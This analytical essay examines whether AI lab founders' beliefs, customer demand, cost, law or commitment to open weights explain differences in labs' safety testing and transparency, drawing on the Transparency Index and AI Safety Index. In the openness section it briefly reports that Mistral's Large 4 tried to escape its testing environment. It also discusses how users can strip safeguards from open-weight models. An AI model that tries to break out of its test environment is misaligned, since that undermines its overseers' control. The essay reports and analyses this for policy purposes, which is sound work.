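Mensch and Shoham both think the extreme scenarios are unrealistic, but Mistral scored 18 and AI21 scored 66. Mistral had scored 55 in 2024, when it wrote its own report and Mensch already held his present view of extreme risk. The stricter indicators and Mistral's lack of participation are more likely reasons for the drop than his beliefs.

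The customer explanation can also account for the sceptics' opinions. Krishna's doubts about AGI suit a company that sells modest models, and Shoham's complaint about unreliability suits one that promises business customers greater reliability. Both men may be right, but they would have a commercial incentive to say these things even if they were wrong.

### Why buyers' questions leave out catastrophe

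Only five of the 100 indicators cover risk assessment, and their definition of risk includes bias, inaccuracy and other ordinary limitations. A company could earn credit for testing whether its model treats job applicants fairly without checking whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen. A bank that bought the model would be liable for unfair hiring decisions, but a pathogen would harm people who had never dealt with the bank.

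The scores show the limits of pressure from buyers. Writer got full marks for disclosing its computing power but only 40% for risks. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed nothing about computing power and scored 60% for risks, the same as AI21. Four of the thirteen companies tested for risks before release and published the results alongside the model: AI21 and IBM, whose heads are sceptical of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic and OpenAI, whose heads have warned of it. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

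Anthropic and OpenAI do best on the subjects that matter most for catastrophic risk and worst on those that a rival could exploit. This could be because their leaders fear catastrophe, or because the companies work at the frontier, where dangerous results are more likely and regulators pay closer attention. IBM, the most transparent company in the Index, is not among the twelve companies whose frontier safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues rated.

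Eight companies appear in both this transparency Index and the AI Safety Index, and the same three rank highest in both. DeepSeek's rank differs most, at fourth of the eight in transparency and seventh in safety. It disclosed how long its final training run took and what hardware it used, but when it released a later model, it published nothing on biological or chemical risk. Its disclosures are much more useful to researchers who want to copy its methods than to people worried about misuse.

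Cohere sells mainly to businesses, so the customer explanation predicts that it would disclose a lot. But it declined to take part in 2025, as did Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple. One company that declined, which Wan and colleagues do not name, told the researchers that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for firms focused on business customers. A seller with a few hundred large clients can answer their questions privately, under contract, and publish nothing. Selling to businesses may therefore lead one company to publish a long report and another to share information only with its customers.

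### How much danger a trailing lab adds

A lab with weaker models can argue that it doesn't need to test them for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker who can already use a better model gains nothing from a worse one. It can also learn from the leading labs' results. If Anthropic's biologists find that a strong model gives little real help with a weapon, a much weaker model probably gives less. The Seoul commitments partly reflect this reasoning, since they cover only frontier models.

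The argument is convincing for a model like Granite, which cost $10 million to build, because an uplift study would cost IBM a lot and very likely find nothing. The argument is weaker for Mistral.

An attacker cannot always use the best model, because the leading labs restrict it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, in almost every major operating system and browser, at a cost that could be under $50 per run. Anthropic did not give the public unrestricted access to it. A criminal who cannot get past Anthropic's controls may get more use from a model half as capable that anyone can download. The relevant comparison for an open-weight model is therefore the best model without working safeguards, which is often another open-weight model.

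Trailing labs also catch up. Suppose a leading lab's model crosses a danger threshold in January, and a lab nine months behind crosses it in October. If the second lab needs six months to hire biologists and to design and run an uplift study, it has to start by April, when its own models still look harmless. If it waits until it reaches the frontier, it will get the results after it has released the model.

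Progress is also uneven, so a lab can trail overall but be near the front in one dangerous skill. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten of the Arena leaderboard when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its Index in April 2026. By October, a later DeepSeek model had beaten Mistral's Large 4 on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index, and Large 4's preview had ranked in the top five. Anthropic had published its assessment of Mythos only six months earlier. The tests differed, so these results don't show that either lab matched Mythos. But neither lab could have safely assumed it was too far behind to matter, and a lab can only find out how far behind it is in a skill by testing for it.

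The last weakness appears when every lab reasons this way. If five labs release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own adds no danger beyond that of the other four, but the public would still be safer if none of them had released one.

Being at the frontier does not guarantee careful practice either. Wan and colleagues chose to score Anthropic and xAI because both are at the technical frontier. Anthropic scored 46 and xAI 14, and the AI Safety Index put them even further apart. Leaders of both labs warn of catastrophe, so a worried founder and an advanced model together were not enough to produce a good record at xAI.

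### What testing costs

Only two of the thirteen companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed what their flagship models cost to build. IBM reported $10 million, with $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the main training run, and later training and experiments. Writer reported about $6 million for computing and $1.5 million for research and development. Neither company listed safety testing separately. Only AI21, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organise the staff who build and release their models, so outsiders can't count the testers at the other ten companies.

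There is no published price for a good uplift study, but suppose one cost $1 million. That would equal a tenth of IBM's whole budget for Granite 3 8B. SSI, which has reportedly raised $8 billion, and Mistral, which most recently raised €3 billion, could both afford it many times over.

Even a well-funded lab needs people with rare skills, and recruiting them takes time. Testing also has large fixed costs. A lab that releases ten models a year can use the same biologists, computer systems and test questions for all of them, while a small lab pays nearly as much to test one. This gives big companies an advantage in testing even when they are no more worried about catastrophic risk than small ones.

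Company size explains little of the variation in transparency scores, though. Wan and colleagues report that established technology firms average 46 and start-ups 36, but IBM accounts for the difference. The five Frontier Model Forum members they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) are among the richest companies in the field, yet all scored in the middle, between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. Forum members did better on published policies, such as rules about acceptable use, while smaller companies were more willing to describe how they build their models.

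Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, even though Altman had softened his tone in 2025 and Amodei had not. The two companies have similar businesses and a shared history. The founders' differences of opinion seem to have had little effect on what the companies disclose.

### The European code and who signed it

Companies with very different leaders have signed the EU Code of Practice. The European Commission's list of signatories includes IBM, Writer, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mensch's Mistral, Gomez's Cohere and Amodei's Anthropic. It does not include Shoham's AI21, Zuckerberg's Meta, Sutskever's SSI or the main Chinese labs. Sorting leaders by their fear of catastrophe would not produce this list, because it would not put Sutskever in the same group as Zuckerberg and Shoham.

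Signing may commit smaller companies to little, because the safety chapter's demanding duties apply only to providers of the most advanced models. The chapter would have had real consequences for Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, claiming that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path (Kroet, 2025). But Meta later signed a separate European code on marking AI-generated content, as did Mistral and Cohere, according to the European Commission. Meta objects to particular obligations rather than to all voluntary codes.

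xAI's choice to sign only the safety chapter is one of the few decisions that fits Musk's stated beliefs well, since he accepted the rules on catastrophe and left out those on transparency and copyright. It also fits the interests of a company that tied for the lowest transparency score. Neither reading is a good guide to xAI's conduct, given the weakness of its own safety framework.

The Commission has only been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). These powers also cover companies that did not sign the Code, so Meta is subject to the law even though it refused to sign.

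Signatories of the Code averaged 45 on the Transparency Index, and non-signatories averaged 34. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code caused the difference, because it was published while they were scoring. Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, also helped write the Code, so he had no obvious reason to understate its effect. The team did find one clear sign of the Code's influence, which was that Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework after the Code had named it as a systemic risk.

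Companies disclose much of what European law requires only to the regulator. The main thing they must make public is a summary of their training data, and this applies to every provider, whether or not it signed the Code. Mistral and Midjourney are a good test of the legal explanation because they scored zero on all 34 indicators about what went into their models. If both now publish summaries, the law will have led to disclosure that their customers and their founders' opinions had not.

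### The reach of American state laws

The American laws apply to companies based on size. California's SB 53 imposes its fullest duties only on developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are well above the revenue threshold. AI21 reported in 2024 that it had trained a model with about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the computing threshold. IBM exceeds the revenue threshold, but a model whose main training run cost $2 million would fall far short of the computing threshold.

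New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of all three state laws to help them distinguish what companies do voluntarily from what they must do. The two are getting harder to tell apart. A framework that a lab published in 2023 was some evidence of its leaders' priorities, but one published in 2026 may show only that the company is complying with the law.

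Because of its revenue test, the law also applies mostly to companies that already publish a good deal. SSI has no sales and no model on the market, so neither California's rules nor Europe's require much of it, though its founder probably did not choose that position to avoid regulation.

Legal requirements now seem to lead labs to produce safety frameworks whatever their founders believe, since the labs of Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk all updated theirs as the deadlines approached. The frameworks still vary widely in quality. The AI Safety Index graded Anthropic's B-, Meta's C- and xAI's D. The law can therefore better explain why a lab has a framework than whether the framework would stop a dangerous release. Independent audits like those Illinois requires could narrow that gap, but the Future of Life Institute's panel warned that the new laws will matter only if governments enforce them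 rigorously.

Founders' beliefs can also affect the law, because founders such as Musk and Mensch argue in public over what it should require. A founder's opinion may matter more when he lobbies over a rule for the whole industry than when he sets policy at his own company.

### China

Chinese developers provide the clearest evidence that law shapes practice. National rules require them to register their algorithms, assess security before release, label AI-generated content, keep records of where training data came from, and train models to refuse certain requests. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, or have its apps removed from app stores. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but most companies follow them because regulators use them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties.

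China's binding rules don't cover frontier risks, which may be why Chinese labs publish little about them. A draft from Shanghai offers early guidance, and the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 signals that national standards are coming. The Future of Life Institute judges that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' leadership on safety.

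The labs' records are also very similar. Alibaba and DeepSeek got the same result on 88 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators. Two companies with their total scores would match on about 59 if their disclosures were unrelated. Part of the difference arises because some indicators are easy for every company and others are hard for all, but a shared legal system is a likely reason for the rest.

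Wan and colleagues caution that a Western scorecard may miss what Chinese companies tell their government. One of the Institute's reviewers criticized leaving existential safety entirely to the state as "complete passivity". Both could be right, because a lab that does everything its regulator asks can still neglect a danger that no rule covers yet. A founder who feared that danger would have to act before the law required it.

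## Belief in openness as the explanation

Mistral and Chinese developers release the weights of many of their models, and several of these companies have weak records on safeguards. Some of that weakness may be deliberate, because a belief in openness implies that much of the safety work is the responsibility of whoever deploys a model. A lab that holds this view could do what it thinks is right and still look careless on a safety scorecard.

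### The case for releasing weights

Mensch told TIME in May 2024 that open source was the only way people had found to govern software collectively. He pointed to cybersecurity and operating systems, and concluded that "the safest technologies today are the open source technologies". He had already signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, along with Meta's Yann LeCun and two Mistral colleagues. Its more than 1,800 signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but said that people abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

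Outsiders who have a model's weights can study its inner workings and test it as often as they like, without an account that the developer could close. The signatories had in mind findings like Enkrypt AI's unflattering results on Mistral's Pixtral models, though researchers can also run such tests on closed models through a paid service.

Supporters of open release also fear that a few companies will control AI, which Mensch calls the main risk. At the February 2026 summit in India, he urged countries to own their infrastructure and embrace open source, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI's Arthur Mensch Warns Against AI Power Concentration*. People who don't sell open models make the argument too. An essay from Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, calls concentrated power a fundamental AI risk that only wider access can reduce. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration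 of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that many frontier lab leaders are thoughtful people, but says an institution that controls access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the frontier's governor.

The American directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 gave this argument a concrete example. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the directive suspended the model within days of its public release. Customers who had built on the model had no say. The-geek.ru's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами* reports that Mistral now presents it as an advantage that no one can centrally cut off access to Large 4.

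Mensch's last argument concerns customers' control over data and rules. In July 2026 he warned companies that closed labs can watch their customers' business processes, and claimed that some labs had used what they learned to go after their most successful customers (The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*). A bank that runs a model on its own machines avoids that danger. The benefit is mostly privacy and commercial independence, and it does little to prevent a catastrophe.

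### The objection

In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight models to allow more safety tests, because the company couldn't take the weights back after release. Users can remove the safeguards trained into an open-weight model. The-geek.ru notes that attackers can download Large 4 and adapt it. It quotes Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos, who says advanced models need monitoring and controls wherever they come from.

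The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out the objection in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He accepted that people also jailbreak closed models, but said that attacks on an open model are much easier to find and that its developer can't repair it after release. This weakens Mensch's comparison with operating systems. When someone finds a hole in open-source software, volunteers write a patch and most users install it. If a released model turns out to help with a weapon, the developer can publish a better model, but the people who want the old one will keep it.

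The same fact supports both sides, because if no government can switch off a hospital's copy of Large 4, Mistral can't switch off a criminal's copy. Which consideration matters more depends on what the model can do. Bengio thought that open releases in 2024 might still do more good than harm, because they helped researchers and the models were apparently too weak to be catastrophically dangerous. He expected that to change, and wanted democratic governments to decide when it had. When TIME asked Mensch whether he could imagine choosing not to release a model openly, he answered "Not in the foreseeable future", saying that his company's models had predictable capabilities.

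Bengio also doubted that open weights would spread power very far, since few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models. He preferred requiring those organisations to accept outsiders on their governing bodies and give trusted researchers supervised access to the code. Supervised access would preserve much of the scrutiny that open release allows without giving criminals a copy, but it would not help a customer who feared being cut off by a foreign government.

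### How openness moves responsibility to the user

Belief in openness can change a lab's safety practices even if the founder has no particular opinion about catastrophe. Mensch starts from what he calls the neutrality of technology. In *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024), he compares a language model to a programming language, which people can use for good or bad. He told TIME that nobody banned the C language even though people can write malware with it. On this view, harm comes from the application someone builds with a model, so the builder should prevent the harm and regulators should watch the builder.

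Mistral's model card for Medium 3.5 gives the companies that deploy the model "primary responsibility" for safety controls suited to their particular use, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*. A lab that takes this division of responsibility seriously will put little effort into restrictions that its customers might want to set differently. For example, a hospital may need frank answers about overdoses that a school would want to block.

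The division works for a hospital or a school, because each has staff who can add controls and a regulator who can inspect them, but it fails when the person deploying the model is the attacker. The comparison with C has a similar weakness, because C does not help a beginner decide what to write, whereas Large 4 can reproduce real vulnerabilities.

One way to tell whether a lab left safety screening to its users by choice or through neglect is to check whether it gives them the tools to do it. For some time, Mistral did little of this. *What Mistral AI builds*, from rgb.ir, lists its Moderation model, a filter for harmful content, among the products whose weights Mistral doesn't publish. In August 2026, however, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that customers can run themselves to screen text and images. A lab that had simply neglected safety would have had little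 reason to build it.

Mistral has also begun to depart from the view that openness carries no risk. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, said that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment, which the company had expected and was able to prevent (Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*). According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and gives a specialised version only to selected partners such as Orange Cyberdefense. Restricting that version conflicts with the belief that openness always makes AI safer.

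### Why dismissal and openness are hard to separate

The table sorts twelve labs by what their leaders have said and by whether outsiders can download their main models.

| | Main models closed | Main models open |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader has warned of catastrophe** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Z.ai, Stability AI (until 2024) |
| **Leader plays down extreme risks** | Amazon | Mistral, Cohere, Meta, IBM, AI21 |

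Some of the placements are debatable. Amazon's placement is based on Jeff Bezos, who founded the company but no longer runs it. Meta counts as open because of its Llama models, and Cohere because anyone can download its Command models, although its licence forbids commercial use. SSI has released nothing, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have said too little for their views to be classified.

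Guessing "open" for the leaders who play down the danger and "closed" for those who warn of it would be right for nine of the twelve. Guessing "open" for all of them would be right for seven, so knowing a leader's opinion helps only a little. Still, there are good reasons for opinion and openness to be linked. A founder who thinks a model can't do grave harm sees no need to keep it from anyone, while one who fears it will want to be able to switch it off. Openness may also influence what leaders say about risk, because a company that gives its models away has a commercial reason to call them harmless.

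Sorting the companies in the AI Safety Index by openness gives the same groups as sorting them by leaders' warnings, except for Z.ai. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, which keep their main models closed, average 1.90, and the other five companies average 0.77. Sorting by leaders' warnings gave similar averages of 1.70 and 0.75. Z.ai's score of 0.88 is close to those of the other open developers, which fits the openness explanation slightly better, but one company is too little evidence to decide between the explanations, and three of the five open developers are also Chinese.

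Testing and disclosure distinguish the explanations better than safeguards do. Belief in openness can explain why a lab has few safeguards after release, but it gives no reason to skip tests before release. If anything, a founder who believed in openness and took the danger seriously would test harder, since he couldn't correct a mistake later. He would also publish what outside examiners need, because scrutiny is supposed to make open models safe.

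Before Large 4, Mistral had published almost nothing about dangerous-capability tests or about the training data for its models, open or closed. In *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025), Mensch described his company as "as open as you can be" but acknowledged that it keeps some trade secrets. A small company's shortage of staff and money, or Mensch's doubts about extreme risk, explain the missing tests better than a belief in openness does.

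### Worried leaders who released openly

Emad Mostaque of Stability AI was committed to openness partly because he was worried about AI. In August 2022 his company released Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone could download. Within a month of his signing the 2023 pause letter, Stability released the weights of its first language models, which were far too small for the pause to cover. When he left the company in 2024, he said he would work on decentralised AI because he was worried about a few companies controlling the technology.

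Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but it ran on the user's own computer, and the user could turn it off. For the second version, Stability removed sexual images from the training data. That kind of safeguard holds up better after release, because users would have to train the model further to make it produce such images well. Developers could in principle also remove information about dangerous biology from training data. Stability's example is only a partial guide to catastrophic risk, though, since an image generator gives little help with making a weapon.

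Zhang Peng's Z.ai is a more relevant case because it builds language models near the frontier. Zhang signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but Z.ai releases open weights and has not published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with being more open than its Chinese peers and with taking some measures against threats from models it uses internally. Zhang may see no contradiction, because someone can want to ban superintelligence and still think today's models are safe to share.

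Z.ai also has a business reason to release weights. A foreign company that won't send its data to a Chinese server can run the model on its own machines or rent it from a provider it trusts. According to Cybernews, Mistral began offering other developers' models to its customers in August 2026, starting with Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Mistral's Mensch calls extreme risks science fiction and Z.ai's founder wants superintelligence banned, but their views on extinction have made little visible difference to how they distribute their models.

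A lab can test a model thoroughly and still publish its weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it released two open-weight models under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. Before the release, its researchers trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that a skilled attacker could do with the weights. This version did less well than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology it did slightly better than existing open models on some tests, but OpenAI concluded that it didn't add much to what was already available.

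This is the right kind of test for an open model, because the developer can't count on its safeguards staying in place. An ordinary test of the released version measures how the model behaves when users don't modify it. Mistral did something partly similar when it gave outside testers a less moderated version of Large 4, but those tests covered cyberattacks, and Mistral is not known to have trained a deliberately dangerous version.

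OpenAI therefore kept up its usual testing when it published weights, which suggests that open release doesn't in itself lead to thin testing. But OpenAI already had a large testing team, built for its closed models, and was able to wait. The models it gave away were also weaker than its best, and it released GPT-5, which was closed, two days later. Google does something similar with its Gemma models, and xAI has published the weights of older versions of Grok. All three companies have kept control of their most capable current models, so they have given up less by being open than Mistral would.

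### Conviction or business strategy

Mistral's policy on what it publishes has changed several times while Mensch's opinion has stayed constant, which suggests that his conviction does not decide the policy. Mistral's first models, in 2023, were open, but by early 2024 its strongest was available only for a fee. Mensch told Gil at the time that the closed models were "much stronger". In an interview with TIME, he said that Mistral had always planned to sell premium features alongside open models, and that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models, only benefits.

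| Model | Released | Who may use the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Anyone, for research and non-commercial use |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Weights not published |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Anyone, for any lawful purpose (Apache 2.0) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 2026 | Anyone, under a modified MIT licence |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Anyone, but selling it as a service requires a commercial licence |
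| Mistral's Codestral and Embed | Various | Weights not published as of August 2026 |
| Cohere's Command R and Command A | 2024 and 2025 | Anyone, for non-commercial use |
| Cohere's Embed and Rerank | Various | Weights not published |

The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the licence for Large 2 was stricter than Meta's for a rival model released the day before (Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*). Mistral loosened its licensing after China's DeepSeek gave away a very strong model in January 2025. Goldman described Mensch that March as renewing his focus on open source to compete with DeepSeek, and in December Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) put Large 3 under Apache 2.0. Any cloud company could then sell Large 3 without paying Mistral. Large 4's licence stops companies from doing the same with that model, which protects Mistral's income but does not prevent criminals from running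 it privately.

Mistral's closed models were not closed for safety either. The company withheld their weights from people who hadn't paid, but Mensch told Gil that it shipped them to some customers and let those customers modify the models. A lab worried about misuse or theft would keep its strongest weights on its own servers.

Mensch may still be sincere about openness. It also helps him hire, since scientists like to share their work, and he told TIME that the mission had drawn researchers away from richer companies. His staff's convictions may therefore keep Mistral releasing models even when his sales team would rather charge for them. Mistral also gave up possible revenue by giving away Large 3. But it has repeatedly limited what it gives away when revenue was at stake, which suggests that it prefers openness but pursues it only as far as the business allows.

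Cohere's licensing is easier to explain without ideology. Researchers can download and study its Command models, which brings Cohere attention, while businesses must pay to use them. Gomez has argued against letting a few companies write the rules, but he hasn't campaigned for open release as Mensch has. Cohere's safety framework still set biological risks aside, so a lab can evidently leave out the tests most relevant to catastrophe without believing that openness makes AI safer.
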